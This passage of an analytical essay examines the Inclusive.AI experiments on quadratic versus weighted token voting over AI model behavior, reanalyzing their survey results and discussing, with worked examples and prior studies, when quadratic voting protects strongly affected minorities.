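In the 20/80 groups, the averages don't reliably show which option won. In the first-round group with weighted voting, for example, tracking led additional user information by about 2 points on average. If five of the 25 participants held four fifths of the tokens and put 10 points more on additional information than on tracking, while the other 20 put 5 points more on tracking, the averages would still show tracking ahead by 2 points, but additional information would win the count by 7 percent of all tokens.

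The winners that can be established show no effect of the voting rule. The only direct comparison is between the two video groups with equal budgets, and the option of more specific facts won in both. A difference in winners between other groups would not by itself show that the rule was responsible, because each group consisted of different people. Blind participants were almost evenly divided between tracking and flags, so two random groups of them could easily choose different winners under the same rule.

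A better test would be to count each group's ballots under both rules and see whether the winner changes. This would separate the effect of the counting from the effect of who was in the group. The 2026 article by Sharma and colleagues links to a repository of research data, so an outside researcher could run this test if the files include each participant's ballot and budget.

### Participants spread their tokens under both rules

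A self-interested voter under weighted voting should normally put every token on one option. Few participants did this. In the first-round group with weighted voting and equal budgets, participants gave tracking an average of 32 percent of their tokens. If everyone had put all their tokens on one option, about a third of them would have given tracking 100 percent and the rest zero. The standard deviation would then have been √(0.32 × 0.68), or about 0.47, but it was 0.195. The averages and standard deviations for all four options imply that at most four of the 27 participants put everything on one option.

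The same figures show how concentrated the ballots were in each group. A participant's concentration score is the sum of the squares of their four token shares. A ballot with every token on one option scores 1, an even split across all four options scores 0.25, and a 64–36 split between two options scores 0.54. Each group's average score can be calculated from the published tables, because the average of a squared share equals the square of the average share plus the square of its standard deviation.

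The six weighted groups had average scores between 0.35 and 0.48, well below the 1 that self-interest would produce. The six quadratic groups averaged between 0.35 and 0.52, although in theory their ballots should have been clearly less concentrated than the weighted ones. In the video study, the quadratic ballots were slightly more concentrated, at 0.52 and 0.46 compared with 0.43 in both weighted groups. In the image study, the quadratic groups scored the same or slightly lower on the whole, partly because they left more tokens unplaced.

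Participants seem to have used both kinds of ballot to show how much they liked each option. One person in the image study, quoted by Sharma and colleagues, called dividing up votes "a good metric for measuring the degree of my preference." This would explain why the two rules led to such similar ballots, since the theoretical difference between them depends on people trying to maximize the influence of their tokens. Participants voted only once, so they had no chance to learn that under weighted voting they could gain influence by putting all their tokens on a favorite. People who voted regularly on a model they relied on might well discover this, and their ballots under the two rules could then differ much more.

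## Which voting arrangement did participants find fair?

The clearest survey result in both studies was that participants rated the process more favorably when everyone had the same number of tokens, although most of the questions were indirect measures of fairness. In the image study, quadratic voters rated their voting method fairer than weighted voters rated theirs, but this difference is uncertain, and quadratic voters gave lower scores on several other democratic qualities.

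### What participants rated

A voter can approve of a counting rule and still object to the way the organizers handed out the tokens. A voter can also approve of both and expect the company to ignore the result. The surveys had separate statements for these judgments, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *From Experts to the Public*, an earlier version of the article on the video study, print the questionnaire. It includes these statements:

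- **Voting method:** the method was fair, and it was meaningful for including the participant's voice.
- **Distribution of tokens:** the distribution was equitable, and it "can result in unexpected outcomes."
- **Influence on developers:** the participant had some power to affect the future development of generative AI.

The V-Dem questions formed nine further scales. Five of them matter most here:

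| Scale | Statements, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Electoral democracy | The vote was free and fair. All users had the right to vote. |
| Liberal democracy | AI models will operate without interference from the development team. I can give feedback without fear. |
| Participatory democracy | I can influence updates in ways other than voting. My feedback matters. Decisions will reflect what users need. |
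| Civil liberties | I can express opinions without fear. I can join any discussion of the decision. |
| Political equality | Wealthy people have no more political influence than others. All ethnic and religious groups have equal rights and influence. |

Few of these statements have much to do with how votes are counted. Quadratic voting, for example, does not make anyone freer to speak in a forum. The image study used the same scales, presumably with similar wording. Both studies also chart a tenth scale, judicial constraints on the executive, but the printed questionnaire lists no statements for it.

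### The image study's results

The table shows the main differences Sharma and colleagues report for the image study. Each number is a regression coefficient, which here means the estimated difference in average rating, in points on the five-point scale. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Item or scale | Quadratic compared with weighted | Equal compared with 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting method was fair | +0.39 (p = 0.037) | – |
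| Political equality | +0.26 (p = 0.058) | – |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 (p = 0.044) | – |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 (p = 0.022) | – |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 (p = 0.059) | – |
| Judicial constraints | −0.21 (p = 0.081) | – |
| Electoral democracy | – | +0.28 (p = 0.001) |
| Distribution can result in unexpected outcomes | – | −0.97 (p < 0.001) |
| Process was decisive | – | −0.43 (p < 0.001) |
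| Process was good at maintaining order | −0.33 (p = 0.031) | −0.31 (p = 0.046) |

The last two rows are confusing, because the team describes these negative numbers as improvements.

### Equal budgets had the strongest effect

Participants with equal budgets rated the possibility that the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes almost a full point lower than those with unequal budgets did. They also gave electoral democracy a higher score. Everyone could vote in every group, so the higher score probably came from the statement that the vote was free and fair. One participant commented, "Everyone had the same amount of voice to include."

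Equal budgets had a large effect in the video study too, raising perceived political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001). When Sharma and colleagues allowed the effect to differ between the voting rules, they got a similar figure of 0.75, which probably applies to weighted voters. The scale's statements mention wealth, ethnicity and religion but not tokens. Participants must still have been thinking of the vote, since a random difference in token budgets would hardly change their opinion of society.

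However, whether people expected an outcome doesn't determine whether it was fair. If everyone knows that five people hold most of the tokens, nobody will be surprised when those five get their way, but the result may still be unfair. The survey statement that addressed fairness most directly was that the distribution was equitable, and neither article reports a test of it.

Neither article reports the favored fifth's ratings separately from those of the other participants in the 20/80 groups. Most people in these groups had small budgets, so the low ratings may reflect dislike of having few tokens rather than an objection to inequality itself. Low ratings from the favored fifth would be much better evidence that people consider the arrangement unfair.

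### Did participants find quadratic voting fairer?

The best evidence for quadratic voting is the 0.39-point difference on whether the voting method was fair. The coefficient and its p-value imply a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.76, so the true difference could be close to zero or as large as three quarters of a point.

Sharma and colleagues don't give the average fairness rating for either rule, so weighted voters may well have found their method fair too, only slightly less so. Participants overall were positive about their voting method. On average, they gave a rating of 4.14 to the statement that it was meaningful for including their voice.

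The effect of the voting rule on this sense of voice depended on the token budgets. Quadratic voting scored 0.62 points higher relative to weighted voting with equal budgets than with the 20/80 distribution (p = 0.003). This interaction could mean that quadratic voters with equal budgets felt especially included, or that those with unequal budgets felt especially left out. The team describes agreement in its chart as especially high for quadratic voting with equal budgets, which supports the first explanation. Perceived deliberative democracy, which concerns open discussion before decisions, had a similar interaction of 0.60 (p = 0.033).

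The lower scores for participatory democracy and civil liberties count against quadratic voting, but the voting rule may not have caused them. Both scales mostly measure what people can do besides vote. An unfriendly discussion in one quadratic group's forum could also have lowered these scores.

The video study doesn't confirm that participants find quadratic voting fairer. Its participants rated the same statement about the fairness of the method, but Sharma and colleagues don't report a difference between the voting rules. They report significant differences on other items, so there probably wasn't one on fairness.

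### What the video study's scores measure

The published article on the video study is easy to misread. Sharma and colleagues write that most participants were satisfied with the process and then give these average scores:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, equal distribution | 3.89 |
| Quadratic voting, 20/80 distribution | 4.17 |
| Weighted voting, equal distribution | 3.96 |
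| Weighted voting, 20/80 distribution | 3.93 |

In the earlier version, Sharma and colleagues explain that these scores rate how well the process maintained order. They look like satisfaction ratings but aren't, so the highest score, for quadratic voting with unequal budgets, doesn't show that participants were happiest with that arrangement or that anyone found the 20/80 distribution fair. The largest gap is also only 0.28 points, which chance could easily produce between groups of about 30 people.

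The published article then reports coefficients of 0.477 for quadratic voting, 0.400 for equal budgets and 1.155 for their interaction, but doesn't clearly name the survey item. The earlier version shows that all three concern unexpected outcomes.

The statement in the questionnaire was that the distribution *can* result in unexpected outcomes, so a positive coefficient would normally mean more worry. In the published chart, however, the item reads "would not result in unexpected outcome." The team presumably reversed the scores so that a higher number means less worry, which fits its conclusion that quadratic voting and equal budgets reduced people's concerns.

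If so, almost the whole effect comes from the group with quadratic voting and equal budgets. The four groups were nearly the same size, so the overall effect of quadratic voting should be close to the average of its effects under equal and unequal budgets. That average is 0.477, and the two effects differ by 1.155, so quadratic voting improved the rating by about 1.05 points when budgets were equal and lowered it by about 0.10 when they were unequal. By the same reasoning, equal budgets improved the rating by about 0.98 points among quadratic voters but lowered it by about 0.18 among weighted voters. The group with both quadratic voting and equal budgets was much less worried than the other three, which hardly differed from one another.

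In both studies, the reported interactions show quadratic voting doing better with equal budgets, although the rule should be most reassuring when budgets are unequal. When people split their budgets alike, it shrinks a 16-fold gap in tokens to a fourfold gap in votes. One participant in the video study made this point, saying that if someone else had more tokens, "that's actually not the number that would apply rather square root." The ratings may reflect a general liking for the arrangement more than a judgment of how it divides power.

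### Opposite results on liberal democracy

Sharma and colleagues report in the earlier version of the video article that quadratic voting raised perceived liberal democracy by 0.25 points (p = 0.036) and political equality by 0.49 points (p = 0.037). The published article repeats this conclusion in its abstract but leaves out the coefficients. In the image study, quadratic voters rated liberal democracy 0.21 points lower than weighted voters did (p = 0.059).

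The two estimates are almost half a point apart, and a rough calculation from the coefficients and p-values puts the true gap between 0.15 and 0.79 points. Random variation among participants therefore does not easily explain the difference, even though the image study's result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

The difference might be real, since the studies had different participants and topics. But a counting rule seems unlikely to change anyone's fear of giving feedback, or their belief that developers will leave a model alone, in either study. With ten scales to compare, one such conflict could also arise by chance. The average of the two estimates, weighted by precision, is almost exactly zero, so there is no good evidence that quadratic voting affects perceived liberal democracy.

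Political equality is a better argument for quadratic voting, because quadratic voters rated political equality higher in both studies. Combining the estimates in the same way gives an increase of about 0.32 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.55). The effect is plausible, since quadratic voting reduces the advantage of having more tokens, but it is smaller than the 0.81 points that equal budgets added in the video study.

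### Negative numbers that the team describes as improvements

Sharma and colleagues write that participants with equal budgets found the process more decisive, but the coefficient is negative (−0.43). This is probably because of how the questionnaire was worded. In the video study, the statement was that the process was "indecisive," so a lower score meant a more decisive process. If the image study used the same statement, the team's description is correct.

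The team also describes other negatively worded items in positive terms. It reports a correlation of −0.28 between trust in AI's capabilities and perceived electoral democracy, and says that the two rise together. The video questionnaire's statement about trust is "I do not fully trust the abilities of an AI model." Disagreeing with it indicates trust, so the negative correlation is consistent with the team's description.

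This doesn't explain the results on maintaining order. The team says that quadratic voting and equal budgets each improved this rating in the image study, but both coefficients are negative. The item is worded positively in both studies (the process "was good at maintaining order"), so either the team reversed its scores in the regression or the team's description is wrong.

The 2026 article includes the image study's full survey in a supplement and links to the research data, so other researchers could check the coding. Until someone does, the ratings for maintaining order shouldn't count as evidence for or against any voting arrangement.

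### Many tests and no reported correction

A survey with many questions is likely to produce some significant differences by chance. The image study had 23 outcomes: three statements about the process, ten about voting methods and power, and ten V-Dem scales. If the voting rule had no effect on any of them, testing all 23 at the usual 0.05 threshold would give about one significant result on average. The team could also test each outcome for an effect of the token distribution and for an interaction between the two, making 69 possible tests in all.

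Researchers can correct for this by using a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Neither article mentions any correction.

With 23 tests, the threshold would be about 0.002. None of the reported differences between quadratic and weighted voting in the image study would meet it, including the one on fairness. The smallest p-value among them, 0.022 for civil liberties, is about ten times the threshold, and that result favored weighted voting. The interaction on sense of voice (p = 0.003) would narrowly miss the threshold. The effects of equal budgets on unexpected outcomes, decisiveness and electoral democracy would meet it.

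The video study had about 20 outcomes, so its threshold would be similar. The effect of equal budgets on political equality would pass easily and the interaction on unexpected outcomes (p = 0.002) would pass narrowly, but the separate effects of quadratic voting would not pass.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when answers are correlated, as they probably are when someone who likes the process rates everything highly. A real effect can fail it. But the fairness result needs to be tested in a new study, with this item chosen in advance as the main outcome.

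### Participants saw only one arrangement

Because nobody used more than one arrangement, the surveys don't show which rule people would choose after trying both.

One quadratic voter in the image study, who had never used the method before, called it "one of the fairest voting and decision-making experiences." The voter also liked being able to "assign a weighted value to each item," which weighted voters could do too. Voters who give such praise may be reacting to having several votes to divide up rather than to the square-root rule.

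The articles don't report any test of whether participants understood their voting rule. In the image study, participants could ask an AI agent to explain it. The comment about square roots in the video study shows that at least one participant understood a central feature of quadratic voting, but a few selected comments can't show how common this was. Explaining quadratic voting more clearly could raise its ratings if people who understand it like it better, but if they like it less, its fairness advantage might disappear as people gain experience with it.

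The result of a vote could also influence how fair people think it was, since losers have more reason to blame the rule. Neither article compares the ratings of people whose favorite option won with those of people whose favorite lost. In the video study, many participants probably didn't know the result when they answered, because the team asked them to finish their tasks within 24 hours of signing in but kept the vote open for 48 hours. Some of them might have rated the process as less fair after learning that their favorite had lost.

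In a better experiment, each participant would vote under both rules, in random order. Researchers would check that participants understood the counting, then ask them to rate fairness before and after learning the winner.

### Would developers act on the vote?

Participants in the image study were generally positive about the whole process. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 6.23 for the statement that the experience was enjoyable or meaningful and 5.80 for the statement that they would trust the process to settle the question of stereotypes in a way that reflects public consensus.

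Sharma and colleagues present these as averages for 177 people, but the published percentages fit 138. For example, 46.4 percent strongly agreed that the experience was enjoyable or meaningful, 39.1 percent agreed and 10.9 percent somewhat agreed. These percentages match 64, 54 and 15 people out of 138, but no whole number out of 177 gives any of them. About 39 people's answers therefore seem to be missing, and the averages are too high if dissatisfied participants were more likely to skip the questions. The results would probably still be positive overall. If all 39 had answered "neutral" on trust, the average would still be 5.4.

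The V-Dem ratings may also be too high because some participants may tend to agree with most statements they read. In the video study, Sharma and colleagues found that people who rated deliberative democracy highly tended to express more trust in AI companies (a correlation of 0.44) and to perceive more AI risks (0.51). The team takes this to mean that people can worry about AI and still believe in public discussion, but a tendency to agree could also explain it. That tendency would raise the scores in all groups without necessarily affecting the differences between them.

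Like the blind participant who was "skeptical that developers will do the right thing," Republicans and independents in the video study raised concerns about what developers would do after the vote. Even so, Republicans agreed more strongly than Democrats, by about half a point, that they could contribute to shaping generative AI (p = 0.007). The team suggests government guidelines and later audits to make sure that companies carry out such decisions, which neither voting rule could ensure.

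The published comments illustrate what participants thought, but their exact wording is unreliable. In the first report on the image study, Sharma and colleagues attribute the phrase "unique perspective when it comes to AI and accessibility" to the skeptical participant, but in the 2026 article it appears in a comment from someone who expects developers to use the contributions appropriately. The later version of the comment about the "fairest" voting experience adds that "no one had special influence," which makes it sound like direct support for equal voting power. The team had promised not to identify anyone through quotations, so it may have paraphrased or combined some answers.

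## When does expressing intensity help a strongly affected minority?

Expressing intensity helps a strongly affected minority when the majority would rather use its votes on something else. If everyone has the same number of tokens and can use them on only one yes-or-no question, the larger side wins under quadratic voting, as it does under majority rule. Participants in the Inclusive.AI experiments voted on a single proposal, so quadratic voting could give minorities little of the protection its advocates intend.

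### Buying votes with money

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, make the political case for quadratic voting. Majority rule gives everyone an equal chance to influence a decision, they argue, but no extra weight to people with more at stake. Democracies have tried to correct this with supermajority rules, court-enforced rights and other devices, but Posner and Weyl think these all work badly. A two-thirds rule, for example, lets 34 people out of 100 block a change even if they hardly care about it. (Posner and Weyl also had a commercial interest in the alternative, as cofounders of a startup that wanted to sell quadratic voting.)

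The reasoning is much the same as for tokens when voters pay v² dollars for v votes, as in the original version of the rule. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) applies this reasoning to a question with two possible outcomes. If a voter's preferred outcome is worth u dollars to them, and p is again the chance that one more vote decides the result, the voter stops buying when 2v equals p × u. If p is the same for everyone, the side with more at stake in total therefore wins. Only a quadratic price has this effect, because it is the only one that makes the price of the next vote rise in proportion to the votes a person already has.

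Suppose 30 people would each pay $50 to stop a change and 70 people would each pay $10 to get it. The minority has $1,500 at stake and the majority has $700. If p is 2 percent, each member of the minority buys half a vote for 25 cents and each member of the majority buys a tenth of a vote for 1 cent, so the minority wins by 15 votes to 7.

### What the efficiency result assumes

This argument assumes that every voter has the same chance of deciding the result. Lalley and Weyl show that this assumption is false but close enough to the truth in a large electorate. In their model, each voter knows what the outcome is worth to them but knows only the distribution of other voters' values, which are independent of one another. Each voter buys the number of votes that is best for them, given how the others behave. They prove that the expected loss from choosing the wrong side shrinks toward zero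 as the number of voters grows.

When the two sides have about the same amount at stake on average, almost everyone buys votes in proportion to how much they value the outcome. When one side is clearly ahead, its members expect to win, so each buys very few votes. If close results are settled sharply enough, a single extreme opponent can then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The theorem still holds, because doubling the electorate roughly halves the chance that it includes such a person. But the theorem is about large electorates and offers little guidance for groups of 18 to 30 people, like those on Inclusive.AI.

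More importantly, Inclusive.AI used tokens instead of money. In the example with dollars, the majority bought few votes because its members had better uses for their money. Tokens have no use after the vote, so voters with mild preferences have no reason to hold them back. Lalley and Weyl warn that their results have no direct implications for Hylland and Zeckhauser's earlier model of voting on many issues without money. That model is closer to a token budget than their own is.

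### One question and nothing else to spend on

Suppose 100 voters each have 100 tokens and vote quadratically on a single yes-or-no question. Thirty strongly oppose a change, and 70 mildly favor it. Everyone who wants to influence the result spends all their tokens and casts 10 votes, so the minority loses 300 to 700. It would also lose 30 to 70 under majority rule and 3,000 to 7,000 under weighted voting.

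The minority could win only if the other 70 left more than four fifths of their tokens unspent out of consideration for people with more at stake. But in every Inclusive.AI group, participants spent at least 84 percent of their tokens on average.

### Adding a second question

Suppose the same 100 tokens have to cover two questions. The 30 care only about the first. The 70 care three times as much about the second as about the first, and they disagree among themselves on the second, so they have a reason to spend tokens on it.

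If a vote is equally likely to be decisive on either question, a self-interested voter divides tokens in proportion to the square of each question's value to them. The majority's values are 1 and 3, and their squares are 1 and 9, so each of the 70 spends 10 tokens on the first question and 90 on the second. Ten tokens buy 3.16 votes, so together the 70 cast about 221 votes on the first question. The 30 still cast 300 votes on it and win.

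A slightly smaller minority could win too. With 25 intense voters against 75 mild ones, the minority wins 250 to 237, but with 24 against 76, it loses 240 to 240.3.

Expressing intensity therefore protects the minority only to the extent that the majority cares more about the other question. Ten users who can't do their jobs with a new setting would outvote 90 who mildly like it only if those 90 cared roughly nine times as much about something else on the ballot.

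The result also depends on the majority disagreeing about the second question. If all 70 agreed on it and the 30 spent nothing on it, the majority could win both questions. Each majority member would need to spend only 19 tokens on the first question to give their side 305 votes to the minority's 300, leaving each with 81 tokens for the second. A majority that anticipates the minority's vote and acts together can therefore remove that protection.

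### The shared budget protects, and the quadratic price limits it

Weighted voting would protect the minority in the two-question example even more than quadratic voting does, so the example doesn't favor quadratic voting in particular. Under weighted voting, if votes on the two questions are equally likely to be decisive, each of the 70 should put all 100 tokens on the second. Nobody would oppose the minority on the first question, so even a single intense voter would win it by 100 votes to 0.

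Quadratic voting prevents this because the first votes on any question take few tokens. It's always worth putting a few tokens on a question one cares about a little, and if many people do so, they can outvote a very small group.

People may not vote so strategically, and Inclusive.AI's participants generally didn't. Suppose instead that members of the majority split their tokens under weighted voting in simple proportion to their values, for example 25 and 75. The minority still needs fewer people than under quadratic voting:

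| How much more the majority values the second question | Smallest winning minority out of 100, quadratic voting | Smallest winning minority out of 100, weighted voting with proportional splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 31 | 26 |
| 3 times | 25 | 21 |
| 5 times | 17 | 15 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9 |

Both rules protect the minority by making the majority split one budget across several questions. The quadratic rule makes it harder for a small group to win. That can be good, since few people would want one user to be able to veto a change that 99 others mildly prefer. But it makes quadratic voting a choice for balancing how many people want something against how strongly they want it, rather than for giving minorities the most power.

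### Narrow interests can look like strong ones

Even with a second question, a ballot shows only relative preferences. The 30 voters cast 300 votes on the first question because they don't care about the second. They would cast the same 300 if the first question mattered only slightly to them.

Suppose the first question matters equally to all 100 voters, and everything else stays the same. Together, the 70 now have more than twice as much at stake on that question as the 30 do, but they still lose by 300 to 221. If voters bought votes with money, and money were worth the same to each of them, the 70 would win because their total stake is larger.

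The opposite mistake can also happen. Suppose both questions affect the 30 equally and severely. Each then spends 50 tokens on each question, and they lose the first by 212 to 221. Blind users might be in this position if one ballot covered both image descriptions and voice controls. A group that an AI product affects in many ways has to spread its tokens across more questions than a group with a single complaint.

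This gives considerable power to whoever writes the ballot. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, warns that a version of the rule in which everyone gets the same number of points for many elections could make agenda-setting more important. In the two-question example, a company that wanted the majority to win the first question could remove the second, or add another that the minority would have to spend points on.

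In the image study, Sharma and colleagues warn that quadratic voting may overrepresent smaller groups relative to their share of the population, and they call for research on this tradeoff. Winning one question doesn't by itself show overrepresentation, since the 30 give up all influence over the other question in return. The warning is more serious when a small group wins because its interests are narrow and other people have many concerns.

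### One proposal with four options

Inclusive.AI's single proposal is similar to the one-question example but had four options. A majority that likes several of them may split its tokens, which can help a minority with a single favorite.

Suppose 40 voters care only about option A, while the other 60 slightly prefer B but like C and D almost as much. Under one person, one vote, B wins 60 to 40. Under quadratic voting, each of the 60 puts 34 tokens on B and 33 each on C and D, so B gets about 350 votes and loses to A, which gets 400.

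But quadratic voting can also take a victory away from a minority. Suppose 30 voters care only about A, and the other 70 like B, C and D almost equally but have different favorites. If each person has one vote, the 70 might split 24, 23 and 23, and A wins with 30 votes. Under quadratic voting, each of the 70 supports B, C and D, which get about 404 votes each, and A loses with 300. The quadratic count hurt the minority in the seven-voter election for the same reason.

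In this second case, the quadratic result may well be fairer, because most voters don't want A. Whether a minority on a ballot like Inclusive.AI's would do better with quadratic voting or with single votes depends on the size of the minority and how the other voters' preferences are divided, so we can't tell from theory alone.

### Did marginalized voices gain more influence?

Sharma and colleagues claim in both studies that quadratic voting gave marginalized voices significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but nobody in either study cast an ordinary single vote. Besides that comparison, the researchers would have needed to identify a marginalized group among the voters, find out what it wanted, and check how often it got its way. They didn't do this in either study, so no statistical test supports the word "significantly."

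The closest result to one about a minority is the Republicans' somewhat greater support for the feedback loop in the video study. There is no sign that quadratic voting helped that option, which received an average of about 19 percent of the tokens under both rules. In the image study, everyone in a round belonged to the same underserved population, so members of that population would have chosen the winner under any voting rule.

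Adding a single-choice condition would have required many more participants, which is a fair reason for omitting it. Without that condition, though, the experiments provide no direct comparison with single-choice voting.

The team's broader rationale also has some merit. Quadratic voting limits the power of "whales," people who hold enough tokens to dominate a DAO, although one person, one vote has no whales. Sharma and colleagues are right that voters who have to spend more for each additional vote can concentrate on issues they care about deeply, as long as there is more than one issue.

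The researchers' proposed "Challenge this Response" button could provide those issues, because it would lead to votes on politics, health, education and other subjects. If each user had one budget for many such votes, someone who cared mainly about accessibility could save tokens for it while others spent theirs elsewhere. But the researchers' description of the button doesn't mention a shared budget. If users got new tokens for every vote, they couldn't save them for the issues they cared about most, just as they can't when there is only one question.

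Existing data might allow a partial test. The video study's survey asked participants whether the use case was relevant to them and whether they felt AI could infringe on their representation. A researcher with the individual ballots could use these answers to identify people with more at stake, then treat each participant's largest token allocation as a single vote. Counting the ballots both ways would show whether that group's favorite did better under quadratic voting. This comparison wouldn't show how people would have behaved if they had only one vote.

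### Strong feelings, harm and rights

Even if a voting rule measured intensity perfectly, it would not settle whether intensity should decide the outcome. People can want something badly without being harmed if they don't get it. Users who enjoy making demeaning pictures of some group might spend as many tokens to keep that ability as the people in the pictures spend to end it.

People can also be strongly affected by an issue without expressing a strong preference about it. Someone who doesn't know that an AI model rates their job applications unfairly has no reason to spend tokens on changing it. People used to products that work badly for them may also ask for less than they should.

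In the image study, Sharma and colleagues report that participants from the Global South saw a picture of a female nurse as accurate for their countries, where most nurses are women. Participants in the United States were less tolerant of such pictures. If the two groups had voted together, their tokens might have shown which group cared more, but not whether the picture wronged anyone.

Some protections shouldn't depend on a vote. If blind users are entitled to a product they can use, they shouldn't have to spend their whole voting budget to get it, leaving nothing for other questions. Posner and Weyl are skeptical of relying on courts for this, and a defender of quadratic voting could add that rights protect only the interests that lawmakers and judges have recognized. That's a good reason to have a vote as well as rights. A company could set minimum standards first and let users vote on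 the rest.

### Is it fair to give some people more votes?

Posner and Weyl, in *Quadratic voting and the public good* (2017), acknowledge that a political system based on quadratic voting would face ethical concerns. When people pay for votes with money, the obvious concern is that a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so willingness to pay is a bad measure of how much a decision affects someone.

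Suppose 25 rich people and 75 poor people want opposite things and would be equally affected by the result. If a dollar matters only a quarter as much to the rich, each of them will buy four times as many votes as each poor person. The rich will win with 100 votes for every 75 on the other side, although the opposite result would have benefited three times as many people.

When votes are bought with money, wealth can change the winner only if rich and poor disagree, as they do on many political questions, including taxes and public services, and might on the price of an AI product. If both have the same mix of opinions, wealth increases the votes on each side in the same proportion. Equal token budgets remove the advantage of wealth even on questions that divide rich and poor, but they also remove the common measure that let Lalley and Weyl add up what was at stake for different people.

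A second objection is that democracy requires equal influence, whatever people's stakes. In *Political Quality*, Estlund rejects one version of this view, that everyone must have equal power or influence available to them. He argues that a society should accept some inequality of political input if it increases total input, because the quality of its decisions also matters.

Defenders of equal token budgets can make the more modest claim that every voter had the same opportunity to express intensity. In the two-question example, each of the 30 casts 10 votes on the first question and each of the 70 casts about 3. Any of the 70 could also have cast 10, but they used tokens on the other question instead. This argument is weaker when a voter cares about nothing else on the ballot, or when some people receive larger budgets.

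Other critics object to buying votes even when wealth isn't an issue. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* argues that a market in votes is incompatible with treating one another as equals who each have a view on what to decide together. *Vote Markets* defends such markets, arguing that they needn't increase political inequality. It also argues that requiring votes to serve the common good would justify unwelcome limits on political freedom, including on equal suffrage.

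Inclusive.AI's participants couldn't sell their votes to one another, so the objection to vote markets doesn't apply directly. Part of it still applies, because quadratic voting gives more weight to the views of people who spend more voting credits on them, regardless of how good their reasons are. This seems reasonable for questions of taste, such as whether a summary of a debate should describe the speakers' emotions. But if the question is whether the summary is accurate, the people who feel most strongly may be wrong.

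## What have other tests of quadratic voting found about minorities?

The best evidence comes from a study of four California ballot proposals. In simulated elections based on people's actual answers, quadratic voting let the smaller side win at least one proposal about 30 percent of the time, and it slightly improved the results overall. But in almost a third of the elections with such a win, the majority lost more than the minority gained. Surveys suggest that people with more at stake tend to cast more quadratic votes, though it is unclear how much of this is due to the square-root rule.

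### Four California proposals

Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, surveyed 647 Californians about four proposals that might appear on the state's November 2016 ballot. The proposals would have restored bilingual classes in public schools, required police to report undocumented immigrants, made teachers wait longer for tenure, and required voters to approve very large public building projects.

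Each participant first voted for or against each of the four proposals, which gave the result under majority rule. Participants then divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each issue was to them.

The researchers then randomly assigned about half of the participants to a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. This is close to quadratic voting with a budget of four tokens, where a voter who divides the tokens equally among three proposals gets √(4/3), or about 1.15, votes on each. The other half used storable votes, which give everyone one ordinary vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add to any proposal.

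Participants therefore had several questions to weigh against one another, unlike those in Inclusive.AI. The stakes were modest but real, because the researchers promised $250 to an organization working for any proposal that passed.

### How often did the smaller side win?

Neither system changed the result on any of the four proposals. The immigration proposal came closest. In the quadratic group, it lost by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

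Each group of voters provided only one election, so Casella and Sanchez used the ballots to simulate more. They drew 313 people at random, allowing repeats, from the 313 in the quadratic group with usable answers. They counted these people's votes under both rules and repeated this 10,000 times, then did the same for the group with storable votes. They also tried different assumptions about how people use their votes, from the choices participants had made to those theory recommends.

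To judge the results, the researchers added up the importance points of everyone who got the outcome they wanted on each proposal. A voting rule's share of the possible gain is (W − R) ÷ (W* − R), where W is this total, R is the average total from deciding every proposal by a coin flip, and W* is the highest possible total. A rule scores 100 percent if every proposal goes to the side with more points.

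These are the averages across the different assumptions:

| Simulated elections | Elections with at least one minority win | Share of possible gain, majority rule | Share of possible gain, new rule | Elections with a minority win that lowered the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, own group | 30% | 94% | 98% | 31% |
| Storable votes, own group | 35% | 71% | 85% | 11% |
| Quadratic voting, both groups combined | 34% | 89% | 97% | 13% |
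| Storable votes, both groups combined | 18% | 89% | 94% | 14% |

The last column is a percentage of the elections with a minority win. In the first row, roughly 21 of every 100 elections had a minority win that raised the total, and 9 had one that lowered it. When the researchers used only participants' actual choices, the share of minority wins that lowered the total was slightly higher, at 36 percent. The combined figures look better for quadratic voting, but they leave out the actual choices because nobody had used both systems.

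The average gain over majority rule was small because majority rule already worked well on these proposals. Casella and Sanchez found no statistically significant differences in this gain within either group. But both systems spread victories more evenly, because people won more often on the issues that mattered most to them.

### A minority of 49 percent

A "minority" in this study was whichever side had fewer voters on a proposal. On immigration, that was 130 of 266 voters, or 49 percent. Such a close result can easily change from one simulated election to the next, because drawing 313 people at random typically moves the margin by about 16 votes. The immigration proposal probably accounts for most of the minority wins.

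The simulations therefore show mainly that quadratic voting can swing a close vote to the side that cares more. They provide little evidence about a group as small as the ten users in a hundred who can't do their jobs with a new setting.

Everyone had 100 importance points, so the points also have the same weakness as a quadratic ballot. Someone whose family might face deportation counted the same as someone mildly interested in all four proposals. If a proposal's supporters had much more at stake across the whole ballot than its opponents, the researchers' measure of welfare would not have shown it.

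Quadratic voters concentrated their votes more than theory recommends, the opposite of what weighted voters did on Inclusive.AI. Forty percent chose the single heavy vote, although only 24 percent should have, judging by their importance points. Casella and Sanchez found that quadratic voting worked better in their data when they added one ordinary vote on each proposal, which reduced the effect of this overconcentration.

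The same design would suit decisions about AI behavior. Researchers could ask a mixed group of users to vote on several settings of a model and to rate the importance of each. They could then check how often blind users won the vote on the settings that affected them most, and how many importance points the other users lost as a result.

### Do quadratic ballots show how much people care?

A voting rule can respond to how strongly people feel only if their ballots reveal it. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten tested whether ballots do so by asking a representative sample of 3,551 US adults about ten policies in October 2018. One group used an ordinary rating scale (a Likert scale) to say how strongly they favored or opposed each policy. A second group used the same scale and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. A third group used quadratic voting,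 with 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies.

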